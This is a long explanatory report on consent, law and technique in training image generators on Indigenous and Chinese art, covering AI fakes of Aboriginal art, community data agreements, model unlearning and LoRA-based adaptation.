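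The Wandjina, a creation spirit associated with rain, is sacred to the Worrora, Ngarinyin and Wununbul peoples of north-western Australia. AAP FactCheck's *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* examined a Facebook picture captioned as ancient Wandjina rock art. The picture appears to be AI-generated, and local experts said it didn't match the region's art. The real paintings are far too old for copyright, so a developer who kept only public-domain images could include photographs of them but exclude a canvas by a living artist who would have gladly licensed it.

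Body markings raise the same problem. According to Arts Law's *The problem with AI generated images*, each Aboriginal language group has its own markings, which can hold sacred knowledge, and strict rules govern their design and use. An old photograph of a ceremony may be legal to copy even though the people in it would never have allowed strangers to reproduce their markings. Charlton describes a related worry, that AI models could reveal secret knowledge and strip it of its context.

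Indigenous artists make many works for sale to anyone, so it would be wrong to treat all their art as restricted. But selling a painting doesn't give the buyer permission to train a model on it.

| Images | Copyright | Community authority | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century ink landscapes | Expired | Usually none | Use them, within the museum's terms |
| Recent ink landscapes | The painter or heirs | Usually none | Ask the copyright holder |
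| Clan designs painted by a living artist | Usually the artist | The clan | Ask both |
| Old photographs of ceremonies or secret objects | Often expired | The community | Leave them out unless the community proposes using them |

It can be hard to find out who speaks for a community. A museum may own an object without having any authority over its design, and two families may both claim that authority. If the developer can't find the right people, or they disagree, the developer should leave the images out of the training data. The drawback is that this could exclude a tradition whose practitioners are scattered, but adding images later is much easier than removing their influence from a trained model.

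### Principles, labels and licences

In 2019, the international Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement the older FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset could meet all four FAIR principles and still contain pictures that a community never agreed to share.

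The developer of an art dataset can apply the CARE principles by writing down how the project will meet each one. For collective benefit, the developer states what the community will get, such as a teaching tool or an income. For authority to control, the developer names the people who can refuse a use. For responsibility, the developer names someone to answer the community's questions and report back to it. For ethics, the developer lets the community judge possible harms, including those from later uses.

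Traditional Knowledge labels attach a community's rules to individual records. Local Contexts, an organisation founded by Jane Anderson and Kim Christen in 2010, provides the system. A community can use a label to name the clan responsible for a design, state that only women should see an image, or ask for non-commercial use only, and it can write the explanation in its own words. Developers and museums may not issue these labels, but they can attach a separate notice that a community may have an interest in the material.

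Each label in a dataset needs its own field, because a restriction stored only in the caption would disappear when a developer replaced the caption. Processing also has to preserve that field, and the training software should skip any record whose label rules out the intended use.

Community licences set conditions on how data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, created the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori principle of guardianship, for its language data. People who want the data have to ask, and the benefits are supposed to return to Māori. An art centre could write similar terms, but they would bind only people who accept them or who need its permission to copy something. If a photograph in the centre's collection is in the public domain, someone who finds a copy elsewhere can usually ignore the licence.

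The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, came out of workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. The contributors did not claim to speak for all Indigenous people. Their first guideline is locality, which means designing a system with a particular community and under its protocols. Under this guideline, a developer can't treat one language group's approval as permission to use "Aboriginal art" as a whole. This work is continuing, and Nichols (2026), in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, reports on a gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, about building AI without extracting data from communities.

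| Tool | Legal force |
|---|---|
| CARE principles | None alone, though a funder or contract can require them |
| Traditional Knowledge labels | None alone |
| Position paper | None |
| Community licence | Binds those who accept it, and others only as far as copyright does |
| Signed data agreement | Binds the parties |

The tools without legal force still help organise a project and show an honest developer what to ask. A developer who doesn't care about permission can ignore them, so a community that shares images should also insist on a signed agreement.

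### Imitations of Aboriginal art on sale

The best-documented case of AI-made imitations concerns Adobe Stock, which sells images for commercial use. Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, found AI-generated "Aboriginal" artworks there, along with many pictures of supposed Indigenous Australians. The people pictured had random body markings, and one man wore a headband with a design inspired by Native American art. Some captions used the offensive term "Aborigine".

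Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, said the pictures were taking money from real artists, whose work is about their lives and families. Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman and a senior fellow at the United Nations human rights office, called Adobe's conduct disrespectful and suggested a boycott if it continued.

Adobe didn't answer many of the newspaper's questions, including those about training data. It referred to its plan for reconciliation with Indigenous Australians and said it was continually auditing and improving its collections. It said its content reflects "the creative vision of its contributors". The offensive captions were still online when the article appeared.

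Adobe's reply is a weak defence of selling the pictures, but it matters for working out which companies trained on which artists' work. Contributors could have used many different generators, so the listings can't show that Adobe trained its own model on Hill's paintings or anyone else's. No one has measured how many sales artists lost to the imitations.

Crikey found dozens of AI-generated images in Indigenous styles, marked as AI-made, on Shutterstock's site as well as Adobe's, and noted that platforms often have policies meant to protect Indigenous culture. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, found more on Etsy, the handmade goods marketplace. Some of the makers could have been First Nations people (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians), but the listings often don't include this information. Etsy introduced new rules on AI-generated listings in 2026, but Sataua (2026),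 in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise*, reports that copied designs and false claims of handmade work had worn down shoppers' trust long before.

Fake Aboriginal art was already a large business before image generators. The Productivity Commission's *Indigenous arts overview* puts sales of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and crafts at A$250 million or more in 2019–20. Products by non-Indigenous authors accounted for up to A$54 million in spending that year, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026). The 7,300 artists who sold through art centres, which are usually community-owned studios and galleries, earned an average of just over A$3,200, so losing two A$200 sales would reduce that income by about an eighth.

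Artists elsewhere have similar fears. In *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, O'Malley (2026) interviewed Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada who specialises in formline design. Morgan-Banke found AI exciting for analysing scientific data but "horrifying" for creative work.

### The law in 2026

#### Australia

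Australian officials use the term Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) for a people's cultural knowledge and expressions, including art, stories, language and symbols. EconoTimes reports that ICIP was still not a legal right in November 2026, though existing laws protected parts of it.

Copyright protects particular paintings but not the style they share. In a 1998 case, a textile company had copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist. Australia's Federal Court held that he had a duty to the Ganalbingu people to protect the ritual knowledge in the work, but that they did not own its copyright. So a community may be able to enforce such a duty against its own artist and still have no direct claim against a company that imitates the community's style without copying a painting.

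Consumer law covers false claims about who made something. In 2019, Australia's Federal Court fined Birubi Art A$2.3 million for selling souvenirs made in Indonesia as if Aboriginal people had made them. The law is less useful when a website labels a picture as AI-generated, because the buyer isn't misled about who made it.

The Office for the Arts' *Scope of the legislation* (2024) says the Australian government's planned law will first cover fake First Nations art, merchandise and souvenirs, with broader cultural rights to come later. The Office's *Consultation update Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* expected a bill in 2025. The eventual aim is to recognise First Nations peoples' rights in their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, with remedies that courts can enforce, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Working group inform protection First nations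 art*. The Office for the Arts' *Australian Government response to the Productivity Commission* (2024) lists a recommendation that such a law let traditional owners decide how the visual arts use their cultural assets.

A law against fake souvenirs might not cover AI training. A company could train a model on clan designs in private and never sell an image, and a user could generate an imitation without selling it. The bill's drafters would also have to decide whether a downloadable stock image counts as art or merchandise.

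ArtsHub's *First Nations intellectual property vs AI* reports that Arts Law, a legal service for artists, objected to a proposed Australian copyright exception for data mining, saying it "gravely undermines" First Nations cultural and intellectual property. The government has since ruled out an exception that would allow data mining without permission. In July 2026, the prime minister said that no company should train AI on Australian art "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). In September, the attorney-general named voluntary licensing as the government's preferred route.

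Australia's parliamentary committee on AI delivered its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the committee supported finding a new way to compensate artists for training, which the music industry opposed. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music rights, welcomed a finding that creators must keep control of their work in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026). The recommendations are not law, and in December Bansal (2026) wrote in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that a law firm was exploring a class action.

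These proposals are mostly about artists and copyright. An artist's control may be enough for a portrait or a still life, but using a clan design also requires the clan's agreement. A compensation scheme would not help a community that would have refused permission at any price.

#### International law

Under Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), Indigenous peoples have the right to control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional cultural expressions. The declaration doesn't bind states as a treaty does, and an artist can't normally use it alone to sue a company.

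The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, has hosted negotiations on traditional knowledge and cultural expressions since 2001. In 2024 its members adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources and associated knowledge, but the treaty doesn't cover art.

Some regional and national laws protect cultural expressions. In 2010, a group of African states adopted the Swakopmund Protocol, which gives communities rights over their traditional knowledge and expressions of folklore. Panama passed a law in 2000 that lets Indigenous peoples register collective rights in designs such as the *mola*, a textile panel made by Guna women. A state can therefore give rights to a community without first identifying an individual author. These rights are much harder to enforce against a developer in another country, so anyone assembling an international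 dataset should check the law both where the work comes from and where the training takes place.

### What participants asked for in 2025

*Back to the Communities* used three online workshops to ask 34 people, from countries including Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico and Myanmar, how to judge image generators. The researchers had planned to turn a list of cultural elements into a benchmark, a standard test that gives models comparable scores. They changed the plan after participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test.

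Participants wanted communities to take part both before and after a system was built. They suggested that companies hire historians, anthropologists and local artists, and give communities a way to report and explain errors. They also worried that this involvement could become another way of extracting data, so they wanted communities to keep sovereignty over what they shared.

One participant suggested that generators should sometimes refuse, with a message such as "we are not allowed to generate anything about this community". This would respect a small community's choice to stay out of training. But if the community's name triggers the refusal, users can easily get around it by describing the form of the art, and the refusal would also stop members of the community from using the generator. A developer should therefore ask the community whether it wants a refusal and who should be exempt.

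The participants also distrusted metrics. Several found pictures "off" but couldn't say why, and some thought a developer could rig an assessment by relying on what is easy to count. The second half of the study partly supports them. Evaluators from eight countries, about three from each, rated 312 images from Google's Gemini. The Swiss group called every image of their country stereotypical and none demeaning, while the Ugandan group called 60% of theirs demeaning, partly because Gemini drew grass-thatched huts even for the capital. A count of stereotypes alone would have made Switzerland look worse.

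Averaging scores can also hide the judgment of the evaluator who knows most. The one Swiss German evaluator gave low scores to pictures that showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, while the French-speaking evaluators missed the mistake. Average agreement within the groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.06 for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan.

Dropping the scores altogether would be a mistake. A developer can't tell what to change from a feeling that a picture is "off", and three people recruited through personal contacts can't represent Nigeria. The researchers kept the scores and used the discussions to explain them, which seems right. Their study was about scenes such as breakfasts and birthdays, and 29 of the 34 workshop participants called themselves experts, so a developer still has to ask the practitioners of a particular art what they want.

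### Erasure and imitation

Leaving a culture out of training data can make it invisible. A participant from Myanmar in *Back to the Communities* had tried almost every AI platform for pictures of Rohingya culture, and the faces and objects were always wrong. The meaningless body markings on Adobe Stock are also errors, and AIhub's *How AI images are flattening Indigenous cultures* (2025) argues that such pictures reduce many cultures to one. A model trained on few correct examples will substitute something more common. The fakes then make it even harder to find real pictures of people who already have few photographs online, partly because richer museums digitise more.

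Including a culture's art in training data can make imitations cheaper and more convincing. Taylor and colleagues warn that greater "inclusion" risks making the harms worse. Experts could recognise the Wandjina picture as a fake partly because the figure looked wrong. A model trained on the real paintings might have drawn the figure well enough to fool more people, but the picture would still have depicted a sacred being without permission.

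The two sides partly disagree about what protects artists. Supporters of exclusion hope that a generator without the data will produce poor imitations that nobody buys. But sellers offered the imitations on stock sites despite obvious errors, and a buyer who wants a cheap background pattern may not care about accuracy. Supporters of inclusion hope that better pictures will increase respect for a tradition and demand for authentic work. That may work for a community that wants to see itself in films and schoolbooks, but it doesn't help a painter whose customers now print their own pictures.

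There is little evidence on how AI affects artists' income. In a July 2025 survey of more than 890 Australian visual artists, over 80% thought AI threatened their income, practice and moral rights, and 73% wanted compensation for training, according to EconoTimes. These are opinions, and not all the artists were Indigenous. Crikey cites research finding that freelancers on Upwork had less work and income after ChatGPT appeared. That research makes losses among artists plausible but doesn't measure them.

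The balance depends on the community and the use. An AI museum guide that describes paintings to visitors can correct mistakes without producing imitations, while a public image generator that sells pictures in a clan's style competes with the clan's artists. A community could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. It could also keep a model for its own members. A developer who thinks representation would be good for a community should still respect its refusal.

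### An agreement for one dataset

Suppose a university wants to train an image model on 1,200 photographs of works by 40 artists at an Aboriginal art centre. The centre wants a tool that helps young artists try out compositions. This invented agreement covers the main points, but a lawyer who knows local law and custom would need to adapt it.

| Point | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | One model, for use by the centre's members for three years; no public release, no sale of generated pictures and no transfer to another developer |
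| Permission | Each artist signs for the works, and each clan's chosen representatives sign for its designs |
| Exclusions | Secret or sacred designs, ceremonies, works under dispute, and works by artists who have died unless family and clan agree |
| Records | Each image keeps its label, the artist's name, the clan and the date of permission |
| Payment | A$50 per work to the artist, A$20 to a fund the clans control, and a daily fee for reviewing captions and results |
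| Control | A committee chosen by the artists and clans approves new uses and can pause the project |
| Withdrawal | An artist or clan can withdraw works at any time, without giving a reason or returning the payment |

The image payments total A$84,000. The artists receive A$60,000 of this, an average of A$1,500 each, which is almost half of what an artist at an art centre typically earned in 2019–20. Paying per image favours artists who produce a lot, so the centre might prefer equal fees. If the university later wants to sell the tool, it has to negotiate again, because a fee for teaching use shouldn't include commercial rights.

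The scope of the permission also has to cover copies and generated pictures. The university shouldn't upload the photographs to an outside captioning service whose terms let it train on them. It should also keep generated pictures off the public web, since another developer could collect them and train a model to imitate the style without access to the originals.

#### What withdrawal can mean after training

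If works are withdrawn before training starts, the university only has to delete their photographs, captions, embeddings and backups. Once a model has been trained on the works, deleting these files doesn't change the model.

Complete removal would leave a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the dataset, *x* the withdrawn works and *U* the removal procedure, the aim is

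U(A(D), D, x) ≈ A(D without x)

Training involves randomness, so the sign means that the two procedures produce the same range of models with nearly the same probabilities. Retraining from scratch without *x* achieves this by definition, but for a large model it can take as much computation as the original training. Developers have therefore looked for methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning.

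Cheaper methods can hide what a model learned without removing it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested seven methods of erasing an object, a style or a person from image generators. In every case, the researchers could bring back the supposedly erased material by searching for special input embeddings, without changing the model's weights. A filter that blocks prompts is weaker still, because it leaves the model unchanged.

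| State of the model | What the university can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The works changed only a small added file | Delete the file and train a new one without the works | Pictures already generated |
| The works changed the whole model | Go back to an earlier copy or retrain | The same, and more if it only blocks prompts |
| Other people have downloaded the model | Stop distributing it and ask them to delete it | Copies the university can't reach |

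Keeping what the model learns from the works in a separate added file, as LoRA allows, makes withdrawal practical. The university could also train one file for each clan, so that one clan's withdrawal wouldn't affect the others. But each file would then be trained on fewer works, an average of 150 if there are eight clans and 1,200 works.

Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, after alleging that it had misled users about the feature. That case concerned consumer deception and doesn't give a clan a general right to have a model deleted, so the clan needs that right in the contract.

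The withdrawal clause should set deadlines. For example, the university could stop using the model within two days of a request, delete the files within 30 days, and retrain the model without the works before putting it back online. Someone the committee chooses should be able to check the deletion. Before anyone signs, the university should explain that it can't recall pictures people have already saved.

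## Adapting an image model to a tradition

Once a developer has permission to use a tradition's images, they must decide how much of the model to change. The options range from rewriting prompts, which costs very little and doesn't change the model, to training an entirely new generator on data in the tradition's own language, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Option | What changes | What it takes | What it can fix |
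|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | The words the generator receives | Hours of writing and testing | Missing details that the generator can already draw |
| Reference images | The pictures it receives with the prompt | A labelled collection and a way to search it | Colour, texture and motifs, one picture at a time |
| LoRA | A small file added to the model | Tens to hundreds of captioned images, a few hours on one graphics processor | A style or medium, and the link between a term and its look |
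| Full fine-tuning | All the model's weights | Thousands of captioned images, much more memory | Several genres and techniques at once |
| Pretraining in the tradition's language | The whole model, including how it reads prompts | Millions of image-text pairs | Terms and subjects that English captions leave out |

An audit can narrow the choice of method. If describing the form in the prompt produces a good ink landscape, a prompt rewriter can supply that description or a LoRA can link it to the tradition's name. If it doesn't, the model probably needs training. Users of commercial generators often can't train them, so they must rely on prompts, reference images and picking the best of several results.

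### Prompts and reference images

In *Kahani*, Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues (2024) tried prompt rewriting on illustrated stories set in India. Newer generators have overtaken the one they used, Stable Diffusion XL, so the method now matters more than the scores. GPT-4 Turbo first listed the cultural details implied by a user's story idea. For a story about a girl called Preeti in Dalhousie, these included a hill station in Himachal Pradesh and a market where people bargain. The model then wrote the story, described the characters and scenes, and turned each scene into a prompt, replacing local words with visual descriptions.

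In 18 interviews, people from different regions of India each compared two of these stories with versions by ChatGPT and DALL-E 3. They rated the tool's version better or equal in 27 of 36 comparisons. This count doesn't show how much the rewriting improved the images, because it includes ties and the participants judged the text as well as the pictures.

The prompt for Preeti's market included Indian details, such as Himachali caps and signboards in Hindi, but asked for a children's illustration in "Pixar style" rather than an Indian one. A standard list of things to avoid included text, sketches and drawings. Excluding text works against the signboards, and reusing the list for ink landscapes would steer the generator away from line and inscriptions.

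Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, found that more elaborate prompts don't reliably correct the style either. They asked for pictures in the style of Qi Baishi, a Chinese painter who died in 1957 and is known for spare pictures of shrimps, insects and vegetables. Three people checked each picture for features the prompts hadn't requested, such as generic mountains and mist, an inscription, or decorative illustration in place of ink wash. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced at least one of these in 69% of 80 pictures, and in 79% when Claude expanded the prompts first. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the rate was 71% with the original prompts and 69% with Claude's. Another prompt-expanding agent, GenArtist, lowered the rates to 55% for Nano Banana Pro and 64% for GPT-Image-2.

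Reference images can give a generator visual information that is hard to describe in a prompt. In *InkIdeator*, adding a Chinese painting to the prompt helped the output match the look of Chinese painting, though one picture lost the birds it was supposed to include. Xing and colleagues built a system that searches an artist's work for small patches and assigns each to a part of the new picture, such as the foreground or background. With this system, the rate of unrequested habits fell to 44% for the two commercial generators and to 29% for four open ones, the best of which had a rate of 40% without it. The system also planned each picture, listed habits to avoid and revised its results, so it's unclear from the experiment how much the patches contributed.

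A retrieval system also depends on its collection. For Qi Baishi, the system found no specific patch for more than half of the elements it had to restyle and used a generic one. For Van Gogh, whose collection was larger and better labelled, this happened for 16% to 20% of elements.

Another option, which doesn't require training the generator, is to make many pictures and keep the best. Yang and colleagues made eight pictures per prompt and let a model they had trained to judge Chinese painting choose one. Choosing can only improve the handling of space if the generator sometimes gets it right. If it does so in one picture in twenty, a batch of eight has about a one-in-three chance of including a correct one.

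### How LoRA works

People customising Stable Diffusion borrowed LoRA from research on language models, as *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) recounts. Many of a generator's layers multiply their input by a large matrix of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For example, in a layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, *W* contains 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 3,072 columns, and *B* has 3,072 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 3,072 = 98,304 numbers, about 1% as many as *W*. Training changes only the numbers in *A* and *B*.

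The matrix *A* reduces the layer's input to 16 numbers, and *B* maps these to the 3,072 outputs. The adaptation can therefore change the layer in only 16 independent directions, which limits how much it can learn and how much it can damage the model. Developers usually start with *B* at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, they can multiply *BA* by a number between 0 and 1 to weaken its effect, or remove *BA* completely.

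Making a LoRA can take very little data and training time. For *SDXL Finetuned with LoRA for Coloring Therapy*, Alfalasi, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one on about ten images of Al-Sadu, a weaving tradition practised by Bedouin women in the United Arab Emirates. This, too, is older work with Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers cropped the images to squares, tagged them automatically, and trained for about two hours. They say that a higher rank brings the results closer to the training images and a lower rank keeps them closer to the original model.

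The study's sample pictures include woven-looking patterns with camels and palm trees in the colours of the national flag. No weavers or users evaluated the patterns, so nobody knows whether they are good Al-Sadu or whether a loom could produce them. The study is therefore only weak evidence that ten images are enough, though it is good evidence that training a LoRA takes few resources.

In *Style Composition within Distinct LoRA modules for Traditional Art*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) used more data and defined their categories by technique. They trained a separate LoRA on the Flux generator for each of five Korean techniques, with 50 images per technique. *Baekmyo*, for example, uses fine ink outlines without shading, while *molgol* uses ink washes without outlines. They say that training one LoRA on several techniques made the pictures much worse. When they averaged two LoRAs, one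 technique often dominated the whole picture, so they gave each technique its own region of the image instead.

Using regions raised the mean CLIP similarity to real examples only slightly, from 0.692 with averaging to 0.697, so the case for regions rests mainly on the sample pictures. The layout of every picture came from a depth map, which records how far away each part of a scene is. The experiment therefore tested line and wash but not composition. For Chinese landscape, the experiment is still a reason to try one LoRA per school before training one for the whole tradition.

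### Why a small set can teach texture but not composition

*Single-Line Drawing Generation via Semantics-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a LoRA trained on 220 drawings, each made with one continuous line. In the paper's sample picture, the adapted model came much closer to the look of such drawings but still used more than one line, so it had learned their appearance but not the rule that the line must be continuous.

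Part of the reason is that a painting provides many examples of brushwork but only one of layout. A picture 1,024 pixels square contains 1,024 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each a small sample of brushwork. Fifty such pictures provide 51,200 samples of brushwork but only fifty layouts, and many of those layouts may be nearly the same if the pictures all come from one school.

Generators also set the layout early, while the image is still mostly noise, and add most of the surface detail later. Lee and colleagues found that nearly clean images carry more information about style, so they ran their techniques separately for the first 20 of 28 steps and combined them only in the last eight. If the caption says only "Chinese ink landscape", an adapted model may base the layout on its original training, so the river may still narrow to a vanishing point even though the brushwork is new.

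LoRA may be able to teach a model composition, because the layers it changes also affect layout. Developers can train on whole pictures as well as crops, choose works with varied layouts, describe the space in the captions, and train more often on very noisy images. These steps follow from how generators work, but none of the studies described here tested whether they teach a model to use high, deep and level distance. Developers should try them on a small scale before paying for thousands of captions.

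### Preparing the dataset

Suppose a museum wants to adapt a generator with 300 Chinese ink landscapes. Specialists should choose works from several periods and schools, including works by living painters who have agreed to take part. They might limit each painter to 30 works so that no one painter's habits dominate. If they can't find enough variety, the museum should narrow the project to one school and name the project after that school.

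Image preparation should preserve the features that belong to the works. For *FolkTalent*, Hada, Singh and Vemuri (2024) assembled 2,279 Indian folk paintings in 12 forms to train classifiers. They removed frames but kept painted borders, because most Warli wedding scenes have a floral border. Developers often vary the colours of training images at random to enlarge a small dataset, but Hada and colleagues didn't, because colour has meaning in these traditions. They did flip images, which would be a mistake with Chinese paintings because it mirrors the inscriptions and reverses handscrolls, which viewers read from right to left.

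#### Scrolls, albums and duplicates

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Yuan-TecSwin*, fine-tuned a Chinese-language generator on 5,043 Chinese paintings, dating from the Qing dynasty to modern times. They cut long paintings into squares that overlap by half. A painting *r* times as long as it is wide then yields

2r − 1

squares. A hanging scroll three times as tall as it is wide yields five, while a handscroll twenty times as long as it is high yields 39. No square shows the whole composition, and the handscroll appears in training 39 times as often as an album leaf.

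Cropping is still better than losing the scrolls, as happened in the model's general training, when a filter dropped every image with one side at least twice as long as the other. A developer can add a reduced view of the whole scroll, state in each caption which part a crop shows, and sample every work equally often. Many newer generators can train on tall and wide images, so they need fewer crops. Album leaves should stay separate because each is its own composition.

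Museums and websites often have several photographs of one painting, and a model is more likely to memorise a picture that appears repeatedly in its training data. Software can compare embeddings to find likely duplicates, but a specialist should check them. Chinese painters learned by copying earlier works, so two similar landscapes may be a master's painting and a later painter's version of it, which may also belong in the dataset.

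The developer should set aside works for testing before cropping anything. Neighbouring squares share half their area, so a random split of the squares would put parts of one painting in both the training and test sets. With 300 landscapes, the museum could hold out 30 works, including everything by one or two painters. All the leaves of an album should go in the same set.

#### Writing the captions

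This invented example adds subject terms and the vocabulary of form to a plain caption:

| | Caption |
|---|---|
| Before | A traditional Chinese ink painting of mountains, a waterfall and a man on a bridge |
| After | Ink landscape on a tall hanging scroll, in high distance (*gaoyuan*). A cliff towers over the near bank and reaches the top edge. Broad, angular axe-cut strokes (*fupi cun*) form the rock. Bare paper (*liubai*) stands for mist between the cliff and the pines. At lower left, a scholar who has withdrawn from office (*yin shi*) crosses a bridge below a waterfall. |

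The second caption describes where things are and how the painter made them. It should call the man a *yin shi* only if the title, inscription or catalogue supports this. Otherwise, "a man in a robe" is enough. Captions should also describe what is in the picture instead of what it lacks. If a caption says "no vanishing point", the model may ignore the "no" and associate "vanishing point" with ink landscapes.

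Long captions alone could leave the original problem unsolved, because users will still type short prompts such as "Chinese ink landscape". Training should therefore use short captions in some steps and long ones in others, so that the model links the tradition's name to its form. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports that ByteDance used both lengths, in Chinese and English, for its bilingual generator.

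Wu and colleagues had 53 people write most of their captions, and collected 57,995 prompts for the Chinese paintings, an average of between 11 and 12 per painting. The writers described actions, positions, colours and textures in their own words. This variety should make a model less likely to associate one sentence with one picture, though the captions were limited by the writers' knowledge of brushwork.

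*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more compressed approach for a Chinese image generator that illustrates classical poems. A language model turns each poem into a comma-separated list of visible things. This makes allusions easier to draw, but a list such as "river, hills, boat, mist" doesn't specify how to arrange them in the picture.

### Full fine-tuning and learning from mistakes

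Wu and colleagues first trained the generator on at least 190 million image-text pairs with Chinese captions, some translated from English. They then trained it for five passes over the Chinese paintings and 3,651 others, which they grouped under "Western" although one of the five classes was Japanese painting.

In a test of the result, 124 people viewed 23 generated images and 23 made by people. They identified the generated ones correctly 51.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. But only five of the generated images were Chinese paintings. Participants also said they took grey or yellow tones as a sign of age, so generated images could pass such a test by looking old.

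The base model also works at 64 by 64 pixels, so a brushstroke one-hundredth of the picture's width is smaller than a pixel. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the model before and after training it on the 5,043 paintings, so the test can't show what effect that training had.

Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, used the original model's mistakes as training material. This is another early study based on Stable Diffusion, and it concerned everyday culture more than painting. People who had lived in China, India, Korea, Mexico or Nigeria for at least five years collected 150 to 200 captioned images per country. For each genuine image *x⁺*, the unadapted model generated a counterpart *x⁻* with the same pose and depth. A LoRA then learned to bring its own output *x̂* closer to the genuine image than to the counterpart, by reducing

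L = max(0, d(x̂, x⁺) − λ d(x̂, x⁻) + m)

Here *d* is the distance between two images as measured by a vision model, *λ* sets how much the counterpart matters, and *m* is the margin by which the genuine image must be closer.

Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from four models on a scale of 1 (best) to 4. For cultural representation, Stable Diffusion averaged 3.07, fine-tuning with a penalty for memorising averaged 2.56, and the full method averaged 1.84. Learning from mistakes therefore seems to have helped beyond the gain from better images.

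The method would have to change to correct how the model depicts space in an ink landscape. Each counterpart had the same depth as the genuine image, so the comparison provided little training signal for changing the layout. A developer could instead pair a genuine landscape with a generated one of the same subject that has a vanishing point. Nobody has reported trying this, but it would take little work because the unadapted model supplies the bad examples.

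### Models that have hardly seen any art

A model can learn a style even if it has seen few paintings before. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and most other art. About 0.7% of the images in a sample they checked by hand still contained some art. They then made LoRAs for 17 artists from WikiArt, using 9 to 50 paintings for each.

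In an online survey, participants saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the style. They chose the adapted model's picture 76.2% of the time over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. But when the other picture came from a method that gave Stable Diffusion an example of the style, they chose the adapted model's only 31.5% of the time. Training on millions of artworks still seems to help, even if it isn't necessary.

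This result is encouraging for traditions with few digitised works. It also means keeping an artist's work out of pretraining doesn't prevent someone from imitating it later. However, the artists in the experiment came from a mostly Western collection, and the judges weren't specialists.

The researchers also traced which training images had most influenced some of the results. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the most influential images were photographs. Photographs are in linear perspective, so a model that draws on them would probably wrongly use that perspective in a Chinese landscape, even if it learned to imitate the ink well.

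The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the cost of pretraining. The photographic model took 11,432 hours on one type of graphics processor, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $23,000 and $300,000 respectively, excluding data and staff.

### Are Chinese generators better at Chinese art?

Chinese companies have good reason to expect an advantage. *Seedream 2.0* points out that CLIP and T5, which many generators use to read prompts, are weak in Chinese. ByteDance replaced them with a language model fine-tuned on image-text pairs, so the generator could learn directly from Chinese captions. It also collected images of Chinese figures, plants and animals, food, scenes, buildings and folk culture, and used a search system to find more.

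ByteDance says the model produces "accurate cultural nuances and aesthetic expressions". But painting isn't on that list of subjects, and the special captions for art describe style, colour, composition and light, which are useful general headings but don't include brushwork or blank space.

Independent tests don't show a clear advantage for Chinese generators. Xing and colleagues compared three of them with three others, using the same kinds of prompt for Qi Baishi and Van Gogh. The table gives the share of pictures with at least one habitual feature that wasn't requested, and a computed distance from Qi Baishi's style. Lower values are better in every column.

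| Generator | Qi Baishi, unrequested habits | Van Gogh, unrequested habits | Distance from Qi Baishi's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent) | 40% | 48% | 73.6 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 49% | 52% | 83.3 |
| LongCat-Image (Meituan) | 49% | 54% | 75.4 |
| FLUX.2 Klein (Black Forest Labs, Germany) | 54% | 57% | 79.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 69% | 70% | 63.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 71% | 77% | 59.7 |

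The Chinese generators added fewer unrequested habits to the Qi Baishi pictures, but they also did so for Van Gogh, so the result can't be attributed to special knowledge of Chinese painting. The German model was close behind them, and with 80 Qi Baishi pictures each, differences of ten points could be chance. The two American systems came closest to Qi Baishi's style, and Qwen-Image was furthest from it. The paper's example prompts are in English, and Chinese prompts might have produced a different order.

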